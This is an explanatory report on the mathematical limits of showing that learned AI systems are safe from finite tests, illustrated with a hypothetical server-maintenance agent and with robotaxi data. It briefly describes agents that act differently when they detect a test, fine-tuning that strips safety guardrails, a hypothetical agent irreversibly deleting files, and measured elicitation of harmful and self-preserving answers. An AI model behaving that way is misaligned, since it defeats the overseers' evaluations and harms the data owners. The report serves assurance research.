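# Formal limits on establishing the safety of learned AI systems from finite evidence

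## What would it mean to show that a learned system is safe?

A learned AI system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Large language models are the best-known example; the software that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car is another. Before putting such a system to use, people must decide whether it is safe enough from limited evidence, perhaps some thousands of tests, a few months of operating records, or an analysis of the system's internals. Engineers use the term "assurance" for justifying that decision. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines it as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, "while operating within its defined scope", will do its job without unacceptable risks "throughout its lifecycle". Mathematical results, some old and some very recent, limit how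 far finite evidence can support such confidence. How strict those limits are depends on what exactly people claim when they call a system safe, including the scope and period the claim covers.

### Policies, properties and evidence

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, to maintain its servers. The agent reads requests from staff, directory listings, file dates and backup logs, and it issues commands to move, copy, compress or delete files. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose a command based on what it has observed. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, writes the policy as a function π(a | h, z). This function gives the probability of each possible next action a, given the history h = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, aₜ) of observations and actions so far and any side information z that the agent has at that moment. The function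 includes z because the agent may have hints that it is working in a test and not on live servers.

A *safety property* is a precise statement of what the system must never do, or may do only with a stated small probability. "Never delete anything important" is too vague to test, whereas "Never permanently delete a file that has no other readable copy, unless its owner has approved" is precise enough. But a system can satisfy a precise property and still do harm, for example by deleting a file whose owner approved the deletion by mistake. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) calls the discrepancy between the intended and the specified function a semantic gap, and no amount of testing against the written property will close it.

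The *test distribution* gives the probability of each situation arising in testing. Here the engineers have copied one server and drawn 2,000 test situations from last year's support tickets. The *deployment distribution* gives the probability of each situation arising in real use, and nobody has a list of those situations. They will include the week when the company buys a competitor and inherits its folders, and the morning when a disk fills up. The agent also affects the deployment distribution, because it will later work with folders that it has reorganised.

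*Evidence* is anything the company can examine before it decides. It includes test results, logs from a trial period, the agent's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the agent does), and facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether the nightly backups run.

### Three claims of rising strength

Let b(x) stand for the probability that the agent breaks the safety property in situation x. Someone who says that the agent is safe may mean any of these:

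1. The *test claim*: failures are rare in situations like those tested. The average of b(x) over the test distribution is at most some small number ε.
2. The *deployment claim*: failures are rare in use. The average of b(x) over the deployment distribution is at most ε.
3. The *lifetime claim*: no failure occurs over the whole deployment. The probability of getting through all T steps without one is at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.

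The test claim is the least demanding. It requires that the testers drew their situations at random from the test distribution and noticed every failure, which can be difficult when a lost file may go unmissed for months. Many published safety results are of this kind. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) examines several, including OpenAI's figure that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content, and finds nothing false in them. Each is accurate for the prompts the developer tested but sets no bound on what happens elsewhere.

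To get from the claim about testing to the claim about deployment, the company must assume that bad situations are not much more common in use than they were in testing. Suppose the agent always fails when a backup looks complete but is corrupt, and never fails otherwise. If one test situation in 10,000 has such a backup, the failure rate under test is 0.0001. If the company then changes its backup provider and 5% of situations have such a backup, the failure rate is 500 times higher, even though the agent has not changed. The company must also assume that the agent treats the same files the same way whether or not anything hints at a test. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) object on similar grounds to benchmarks of alignment (roughly, whether a system does what people intend) that score a model's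 outputs under fixed inputs. The deployment claim does not entail the testing claim either, because testers who look for hard cases may well see more failures than users do.

The lifetime claim entails the deployment claim, but it needs premises about how many commands the agent will issue and over what period. Suppose that the agent issues 500 commands a day for three years, or 547,500 in all. If it fails once in 10,000 commands on average, the company should expect about 55 failures. To keep the chance of even one failure below 1%, it is enough to hold the failure probability for each command below 0.01/547,500, or about one in 55 million, because the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the individual commands.

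*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) uses the same division for a filter that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. To keep the probability of an unsafe episode of H steps below δ, it tunes the filter to let through at most a fraction δ/H of the violating actions. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means roughly that shuffling the tuning examples together with the later steps would not change their probabilities. That assumption may not hold for an agent that rearranges the servers as it works. The paper also gives a version that measures whole episodes and does not divide by H. This version is an improvement for short tasks, but an episode for the file agent lasts three years, and the company would need records of many such episodes.

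The agent also has to stay the same as the one the company tested. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues point out in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that developers certify a model once, as if it were static, and then fine-tune and refresh it, although further training on a few examples, even benign ones, can erase its safety guardrails. Still, aviation already requires a lifetime claim about catastrophic failures, which must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in an aircraft type's whole operational life (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*).

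### Why learned systems are harder to assure than designed ones

An ordinary clean-up script could do part of the agent's job. An engineer writes down a rule that the script may delete files older than 90 days if a backup exists, and implements it in a few lines of code, one of which checks for the backup. A reviewer can find that line and ask whether it is right for every file, including files that don't exist yet. Agarwal makes the same point about sorting programs, which people accept because a proof covers every admissible list, not because of how many lists the programs have already sorted correctly.

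The agent has no such line to read. Rueß and Burton observe that data alone specify the behaviour of a machine-learning component. The training examples are points the intended function should pass through, but they don't specify what it should do between them. Filling the gaps by sampling every case is infeasible, because a situation described by n yes-or-no features has 2ⁿ possible combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 features. The established safety standards for software, DO-178C in aerospace and ISO 26262 in the car industry, depend on a complete and correct specification before the system goes into operation, and Rueß and Burton conclude that engineers cannot readily apply them to AI systems.

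Developers also have no component-by-component account of why a learned system behaves correctly. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes control flow contained in inscrutable weights, without modularity or encapsulation (the separation that lets a programmer check one part of a program without rereading the rest). A fault is therefore hard to localise, and a short patch will not remove it. Developers train and test the whole system case by case, which is a limited way to judge how completely it does its job.

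Rueß and Burton separate the difficulty of the task from the difficulty of the technique. An environment that nobody can fully describe would be a problem for a hand-written program too, and is usually why people chose a learned one. Sometimes an engineer can also keep the safety property from depending on the learned part. For example, a conventional wrapper could refuse every deletion until it has itself found a second readable copy of the file. Safety then depends on the wrapper, which a reviewer can read. Rueß and Burton think such arrangements suit only a rather small class of systems with limited autonomy. The approach looks quite good for deleting files, but it is much less clear what the wrapper should check when an agent may run arbitrary code.

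### Limits of information and limits of computation

Evidence can fall short in two ways. It may not contain the answer, or it may contain the answer in a form that nobody can work out. The planted clique problem, discussed in *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), illustrates both. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among n = 1,000,000 people know each other, and someone then secretly picks k of them and introduces them all to one another. The task is to find those k people from the list of who knows whom. If k is 20, no procedure can do it, however much computing power is available, because chance alone produces a vast number of groups of 20 who all know one another. The critical size is about 2 log₂ n, or roughly 40. If k is 100, the list contains enough information and an exhaustive search would find the group, but that search takes too much computing power, and known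 fast methods need k to be closer to √n, or 1,000.

Both limits apply to the file agent. A record of 2,000 clean tests is compatible with a policy that is safe everywhere and with one that wipes an archive in some untested situation, so someone who has only the record lacks the information to tell them apart. Someone who also has the weights has complete information about the policy, since the weights fix what the agent does with every input, but working out whether any input leads to a forbidden deletion may be beyond any computer. The weights also don't determine which inputs will arrive. That depends on the company and its future, which can't be learned by inspecting the agent.

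Agarwal treats the two limits as separate theorems and illustrates them with a system that has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. The system outputs 1 on inputs above θ and 0 on the rest, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a tester whose queries all miss that interval cannot tell them apart, however fast the computer. This illustrates a limit of information, but the example itself imposes very little limit, because a tester who knows the tolerance needs only one query, at 0.05. An output of 1 proves that θ is below 0.05, and the only aligned system the tester wrongly rejects is the one with θ exactly 0.05. The general proof also assumes that the verifier sees only answers to queries, although Agarwal's definition gives it the system itself as input, and a verifier that can read θ can tell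 directly whether the system is aligned. The argument does hold when the verifier sees only behaviour and the family of systems is rich enough that, whatever the queries, some safe member and some unsafe member give the same answers, as is the case for large neural networks.

Such results limit what anyone can know about a system, but they do not imply that the system is unsafe. A verifier is *sound* if it never passes an unsafe system and *complete* if it never rejects a safe one. If a safe agent and an unsafe agent produce the same evidence, a sound verifier must reject both, even though one is safe. Undecidability results, which show that no algorithm can settle certain questions for every program, have the same form. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that every sound certification method fails to certify some safe agent. Some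 restricted systems and properties may still be easy to verify, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) acknowledges.

The distinction between being safe and being shown to be safe is older than machine learning. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), observed that the requirements for critical software often lie at or beyond the state of the art, more often because nobody can demonstrate that a product meets them than because nobody can build one that does. When a system may be safe but nobody can show that it is, what to do with it depends on who carries the burden of proof. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) puts the burden on whoever makes the safety claim, who must give evidence that hazardous behaviour is absent, including under conditions that the evaluation did not contain.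 This seems right for an agent that can destroy a company's records, but it would be excessive for one that sorts holiday photographs.

### Three barriers

The results that follow come from statistics, learning theory, control theory and resource economics, and were mostly developed independently. This report groups them under three barriers to organise the discussion. No theorem establishes that there are exactly three, and a single accident may involve them all.

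*Unfamiliar inputs.* The agent may meet situations that the tests left out or made very improbable, and its test record need not constrain what it does there. As Santos-Grueiro puts it, two policies can agree on every history that an evaluation can reach and diverge arbitrarily beyond it. The problem is worst when the agent can detect signs of the test, because it may then treat the same files differently on the test server and the live one. Santos-Grueiro still considers testing useful, because it finds faults and bounds behaviour within the range it covers.

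A risk that is negligible at each step may become substantial over a long deployment. The *hazard* is the probability of a first serious failure at a given step, given none before. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the pace of AI development, adds up the monthly hazard rate to get a total H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). At a constant rate of 0.01 per month, this probability is about 11% after one year and 70% after ten. The *survival probability* is the chance that no serious failure has happened yet. It goes to zero as the deployment lengthens if the hazard never falls below some fixed positive level. To keep it above a positive level indefinitely, the hazard must shrink fast enough that its total stays finite.

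*Slow recovery.* Damage may take longer to repair than the agent looks ahead, or than the test lasts. An agent with discount factor γ multiplies the weight of a consequence by γ for every step of delay, which gives it a decision horizon of about 1/(1−γ) steps. For γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, or less than five hours at 500 commands a day. Deleting an old archive to free up space scores well within that horizon. If the auditors ask for the archive in the autumn and the staff need two months to rebuild it, that harm has almost no effect on the agent's choice. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives a worked example in which an agent takes a risky action when its horizon is 100 steps but not when it is 200.

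Tests can be too short in the same way. *Theory of Scene* (2026) ran GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a common resource, for 120 rounds instead of the usual 12. In the pollution scenario, half of the runs under the paper's own method had ended by round 28, long after a standard game would have stopped. In the fishery, the same method kept the stock at capacity until the last rounds and then exhausted it. That is optimal when the game has a known end, but ruinous for anyone who needs the fishery afterwards. The seriousness of such damage depends largely on whether it can be undone. According to *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025), much of the theory of renewable resources assumes that a collapse is irreversible, while a smaller literature allows the ecosystem to recover. On the company's servers, a scrambled folder tree can be repaired,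 but deleting the only copy of a file is irreversible.

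## How much does a run of tests without failure show?

Suppose the company with the file agent can test it under ideal conditions. The testers draw each situation independently from the deployment distribution and notice every failure, and the agent stays the same from the first test to the last day of use. If the agent passes all 2,000 tests, the results support a claim about deployment as well as testing, and a short calculation gives the strength of that claim.

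### The rule of three

Write p for the agent's average failure probability over the deployment distribution. The chance that n independent tests all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 2,000 tests without failure, the exact bound is 0.001497 and the approximation is 0.0015, or about one failure in 670 situations. An agent that failed this often and ran 500 commands a day would break its safety property about three times every four days.

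The 95% describes the test procedure. An agent whose failure rate exceeds the bound would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least one test. This does not mean that this particular agent is 95% likely to be within the bound. Raising the confidence to 99% only changes the bound from 3/n to about 4.6/n, but making the bound ten times smaller at the same confidence takes ten times as many tests.

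To pass reliably, an agent must also have a failure rate far below the bound that the tests are meant to establish. An agent that fails once in n situations on average has only a 37% chance of passing a series of n tests without failure, and one whose failure rate is a tenth of the bound still fails at least once in about a quarter of such series. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Testers who discard any series with a failure and repeat the tests until a series has none lose the guarantee, because almost any agent will eventually pass.

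### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, testers can count hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt), and the 95% upper confidence bound on λ after t hours without failure is about 3/t. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in 10⁹ hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini defend the requirement as reasonable in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

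Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

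Developers repair faults as they find them, but extrapolating the resulting improvement does not make up for the missing hours of testing. Butler and Finelli examined an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it. The line passed the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about another 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing finds the frequent faults first, and each later repair removes a smaller part of the remaining risk. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

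An exception is a system that can be tested much faster than it is used. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system which receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if testers could try a new input every tenth of a second. They set this case aside because a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second. A language model is often closer to the exception, since its developer can run many copies at once without waiting for users. By 2011 cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible for ordinary software too. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that the doubt then concerns the test harness, which supplies the inputs, and the test oracle, the procedure that judges the outputs. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that other writers had attributed to them. The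 level of reliability that anyone can validate depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

### Robotaxis

Self-driving cars are the best public example of a learned system with a long operating record. In RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to road deaths. In the United States, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. They concluded that developers could not show the cars were safe by test-driving them before putting them on the road.

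Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has covered almost exactly that distance without a human driver, with 271.3 million miles through June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes per million miles with a serious injury or worse, against a human benchmark of 0.21. Its published percentages imply about 3 such crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. A Poisson calculation from that count puts the rate below about 0.03 per million miles at 95% confidence, far under the benchmark. For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo's rate is 0.67 per million miles and the benchmark is 3.77.

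These figures come from Waymo, although it takes the crashes from reports that it must file with the regulator. The benchmark also requires judgement. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive and corrects for injuries that human drivers never report. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers. When counting serious injuries, it also classes a crash as "unknown" if the police report has not arrived by publication, which probably favours Waymo. Insurance claims offer a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers. There is no comparable evidence for most competitors. *Where ADS Crashes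 Differ* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate a crash rate for an operator that does not publish its mileage.

The evidence that these cars cause fewer injuries where they operate is strong, but it doesn't settle RAND's question about deaths. Waymo's comparison puts deaths and serious injuries into one category, and a single death would raise the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The national death rate also covers many roads unlike the ones these cars use, which are all pre-mapped urban roads according to Quartz (2026). The conclusion about injuries came sooner because serious injuries are much more common than deaths. At a rate of 0.21 serious injuries per million miles, 14 million miles without one would have been enough to show parity. RAND was also largely right about the order of events, because the cars acquired most of this evidence while carrying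 passengers.

### What prior belief can add

The calculation so far ignores anything the assessors knew before testing. A Bayesian assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and revises it in the light of the tests. Suppose that every rate λ seems equally plausible at first. After t₀ hours without failure, each rate gets a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀), its chance of producing that clean run. Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over these weights gives

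P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a system which has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running as long again. If the file agent has had 90 clean days, the company can be 99% confident of only about another 22 hours without failure.

A flat prior is a questionable way to represent ignorance of the failure rate, since it puts most of its weight on very high rates. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that leans towards low rates, gives even odds of running a further three times as long without failure. Littlewood and Strigini observe that changing how ignorance is represented cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude between the time tested and the time required. An assessor who tests for 1,000 hours and wants a median time to failure of a million hours has to more or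 less believe in the million hours before testing starts.

Few assessors can defend a complete prior, and when the data contain no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior's shape. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below ε." Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after testing that the system meets the required rate p, and reports that confidence. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studied the case of an expert who can state only a partial belief, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied the approach to the problem RAND had posed.

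For a clean run the worst prior is easy to find. Let θ be the initial confidence that the rate is at most ε, where ε is smaller than p. Among the rates up to ε, the one that a clean run supports least is ε itself, so the worst prior puts all of the probability θ there. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p, where it counts against the claim but the clean run does least to discredit it. Bayes' rule then gives a confidence in the claim of

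θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

To raise this to 95%, the assessor needs about ln[19(1 − θ)/θ]/(p − ε) clean trials. The table applies the formula to RAND's death rate, with ε set to a tenth of p.

| Initial confidence θ | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts 90% confident needs just over a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, while one who starts 50% confident needs more than the full 275 million. The reduction also depends on being confident of a rate considerably below the target. If the 90% confidence is in a rate only a tenth below p, the requirement rises to 686 million miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that the method could make the testing feasible for assessors who are already fairly confident. That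 is correct, but those assessors need a basis for their confidence before the testing begins.

The assessor's prior confidence could come from the developer's past record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, starting from ignorance, n successes in n earlier projects justify a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed, so eight successes would give the 90% in the table. But a success here means a system known to have met the extreme requirement, and developers seldom have even one. The prior is the worst case only among those consistent with the assessor's stated confidence, so it does not protect against an assessor who was wrong to be 90% confident.

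Later work relaxes some of the other assumptions. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow a failure to change the chance that the next run fails, as when a car meets the same roadworks twice. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment, in which an operator takes small risks early and uses each safe period to justify the next stage.

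### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A clean test yields very little information if the testers record only that nothing went wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from each one. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses today may elicit a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. They call the chance of this the query's elicitation probability. It may be tiny for every query in a test and still show how the risk grows with the number of queries. The forecast has four steps:

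1. Take m test queries and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads the values between 0 and 1 over the whole number line.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot, for each, the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative slope a.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. The score there is −(ln n + b)/a (the paper prints the sign of b the wrong way round), and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability.

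Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. If the straight-line trend holds, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by two thirds, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst query. The forecast is about 0.05 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 0.26 for the worst in a million. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each might well have shown no failure.

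The main experiment concerned instructions for making 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. A model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all of which are now old. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from a model's output probabilities.

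On average, the forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the scores. In 72% of cases the forecast was within a factor of ten. The other 28% must therefore have missed by more than two orders of magnitude on average, although the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors stayed below 0.02. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous errors for a safety decision, and they occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was closer to real misuse, sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. Its average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

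Jones and colleagues also forecast whether any system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. When no prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, the average error in the forecast probability was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The gain is modest, and a model's answers to such questions may not predict what it does when it acts.

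The extrapolation depends on the line staying straight. A theorem of extreme-value theory says that if the largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches a distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution belongs to one of three types. The line is straight for the Gumbel type. For one of the other types it flattens out, so extending it straight underestimates the risk. Jones and colleagues prefer the Gumbel type by analogy with the smooth improvement of models during training, which they offer as intuition. Their plots often look straight, but not always. The theorem describes only the limit, so a tester cannot use it to determine whether the ten highest of 1,000 scores are already close to that limit.

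A failure with a sharp trigger doesn't show up in the line if the test never includes the trigger. Suppose the corrupt backups that the file agent always mishandles turn up in one situation in 10,000. A test of 1,000 situations then has a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the ten highest scores come from ordinary situations and the forecast for 10,000 situations is reassuring, although the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The method suits risks that rise gradually from query to query, as resistance to persuasion seems to. Jones and colleagues tested it up to about three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set and expect it to extend to billions of queries, which would be at least another three orders of magnitude.

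Other methods look inside the model for the missing information. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests two of them on small models that always pick the most likely next token, so that each prompt either produces the rare output or doesn't. Importance sampling searches for prompts that produce it, draws them more often than they would normally occur, and gives each a smaller weight to correct for this. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores on ordinary prompts and calculates how often the rare token would have the highest score. Both methods did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But if its search misses a group of dangerous prompts, the estimate will be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the omission. Both methods also need an exact description of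 the input distribution, which the company with the file agent doesn't have.

### What perfect sampling leaves open

Even with perfect sampling, the bound applies to the average failure rate over all situations. An agent can meet a bound of 0.0015 and still fail every time in one kind of situation, provided that kind makes up no more than 0.15% of the total. If all those situations arise in the payroll department, that department cannot use the agent. The company could test payroll separately, but the n in 3/n would then be the number of payroll tests, which may be only a handful.

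The bound also assumes that the checking procedure catches every failure. If it catches only a fraction d of each kind of failure, a clean record shows only that p is below 3/(dn), so catching half of them doubles the bound. If the procedure never catches one kind of failure, d = 0 for that kind, and no number of tests will reveal such failures. This is a practical concern when one language model grades another, since both may fail to detect the same corrupt backup.

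Testers also have to count the right kinds of failure. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports federal findings that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, as did five other vehicles. Nobody was hurt, so the event adds nothing to a crash rate, however many miles that rate covers. But the car still violated a safety property that parents would want tested, partly because of the human assistant's mistake.

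Waymo had already changed its software to prevent school-bus safety violations. *NHTSA opened a recall query…* (2026), in The Machine Record, reports that most of the incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when the company said the correction was fully in place. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), in Claims Journal, reports that the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. The correction may still have helped, since the fleet drove some 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone, but the incidents show why the record of one version cannot simply be applied to the repaired version. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that running the program for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a repair.

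*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that calculating a mean time between failures is not enough for general-purpose AI, because developers change their systems so often. Statisticians can apply some evidence from the old version to the new one if they assume that the new one is no worse, but that is often what the company wanted the tests to establish. The company also drew its tests at random from last year's support tickets, so they are not a random sample of the situations its agent will meet.

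## Why can tests not settle what happens on inputs unlike the tests?

This year the agent will meet some kinds of situations that never appeared in last year's support tickets. The rule of three gives no bound for those situations, and neither does any other method that uses only the test results. The proof takes five steps.

### Two agents with the same test record

1. Take an agent A that is safe in every situation, and let the testers run any finite series of tests on it. They may choose each test in the light of the earlier answers.
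2. Pick a situation x that did not come up, such as a folder in the format of a backup provider that the company has not hired yet.
3. Build an agent B that acts exactly as A does except in x, where it deletes the only copy of a file.
4. Test B in the same way. It gives the same answers as A, so the testers ask it the same questions and end up with the same record.
5. A judge who sees only the record must reach the same verdict on both agents.

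The judge must therefore give A and B the same verdict. If it passes both, it passes an unsafe agent, B, and if it rejects both, it rejects a safe one, A. So no judge can be both sound and complete, however much computing power the testers have. If the agents or the judge act partly at random, the same argument applies to the probability of each verdict.

This *indistinguishability argument* assumes that the judge sees only answers and has to take B seriously. A judge who could rule out B and every agent like it before testing could pass A on the same answers. When the safety property concerns an average failure rate, B must also misbehave in a group of situations common enough in deployment to matter.

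### Agarwal's theorem

The second theorem in *No Certificate for Alignment* is a version of this argument. Agarwal considers verifiers whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Such a verifier can make only finitely many queries, and the theorem states that if it is sound, it cannot be complete over the full range of inputs. The proof assumes that, for any finite set of inputs, the family of systems contains two that agree on every input in the set but have different alignment scores.

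That assumption is too weak for the proof, because two systems can have different scores and both be aligned. Agarwal takes one of the pair to be aligned and the other misaligned "without loss of generality", but the assumption does not guarantee this. In the one-parameter example, where the limit on the threshold θ is 0.05, a system's score is 1 − θ. Whichever inputs a tester tries, two different thresholds fit into the same gap between them, so the assumption holds. Yet a single query at 0.05 gives the right verdict on every system except the one with θ exactly 0.05, and that exception disappears if the systems output 1 at the threshold as well as above it. The theorem also requires a family of systems rich enough to include neural networks. This family is not, but the faulty step in the proof does not use that requirement.

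The theorem can be repaired by assuming that for any set of tests a verifier could run, some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same results on all of them. The theorem then follows immediately, but the new assumption is almost the same as the conclusion. One must still show that a given family of systems contains such pairs. This is plausible for large neural networks, since a network with spare capacity can memorise an exception. Agarwal offers a counting argument. Networks of a common type divide their inputs into regions, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the network's depth, and n queries reach at most n of them. But all the regions depend on the same weights, so answers in one may provide information about another. The count alone therefore doesn't show that a safe and an unsafe network can differ only in regions the queries didn't reach.

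Agarwal also calculates how large a range of aligned systems a sound verifier must reject in the one-parameter example. Any n queries divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 intervals, at least one of which has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. All thresholds inside that interval produce the same answers, so if the safety limit is in the middle of it, a sound verifier has to reject the aligned half, whose width is at least 1/(2(n + 1)). With nine queries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and a limit of 0.05, the verifier has to reject every aligned system.

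The result holds if the tester fixes all the queries in advance and someone else sets the limit afterwards, for example if a regulator tightens a tolerance after testing. A tester who doesn't know the limit can do much better by choosing each query after seeing the last answer, because every query then halves the interval that contains θ. With nine queries, this reduces the gap from 0.05 to about 0.001, although Agarwal states 0.05 as a minimum for every deterministic verifier.

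### Evidence that separates the cases only slightly

A safe and an unsafe state of affairs usually leave slightly different evidence, and the argument has a version for that. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, study a gate that looks at the available observations before each step and decides which actions to permit. Suppose that a backup is either complete or corrupt, and that deleting the original file is harmless only if the backup is complete. Define three quantities:

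- α is the probability that the gate permits a harmful action when the backup is corrupt.
- β is the probability that the gate withholds the deletion when the backup is complete.
- δ is the total variation distance between the evidence in the two cases, which is the largest difference in probability that any observable event can have between them.

Then α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof is correct. When the backup is complete, the gate permits the deletion with probability 1 − β. When the backup is corrupt, that probability can change by at most δ, so it is still at least 1 − β − δ. But the deletion is harmful in this case, so the probability cannot exceed α.

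If the company accepts a wrong permission in 1% of corrupt cases and δ is 0.1, then β is at least 0.89, meaning the gate must withhold permission for a harmless deletion at least 89% of the time. A distance of 0.1 is small, since someone who saw the evidence from one of two equally likely cases could correctly guess which case it came from at most 55% of the time. The original argument is the case δ = 0, where a safe and an unsafe agent replace the two backups, and permission to deploy replaces permission to delete. A judge who passes the unsafe agent 1% of the time must then reject the safe one at least 99% of the time.

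Further measurements can increase δ only if they register some difference between the two cases. For measurements with normally distributed noise, Wan and colleagues show that T measurements give a distance of at most s√T/2, where s is the largest difference any probe can produce, in standard deviations of the noise. If s is 0.02, then 100 measurements give at most 0.1, and reaching 0.9 takes at least 8,100. If s is zero, no number of measurements helps. Safe operation is still possible under the inequality, because the gate can permit actions that are harmless in both cases, such as making a second copy. The engineers may also be able to exclude corrupt backups by design.

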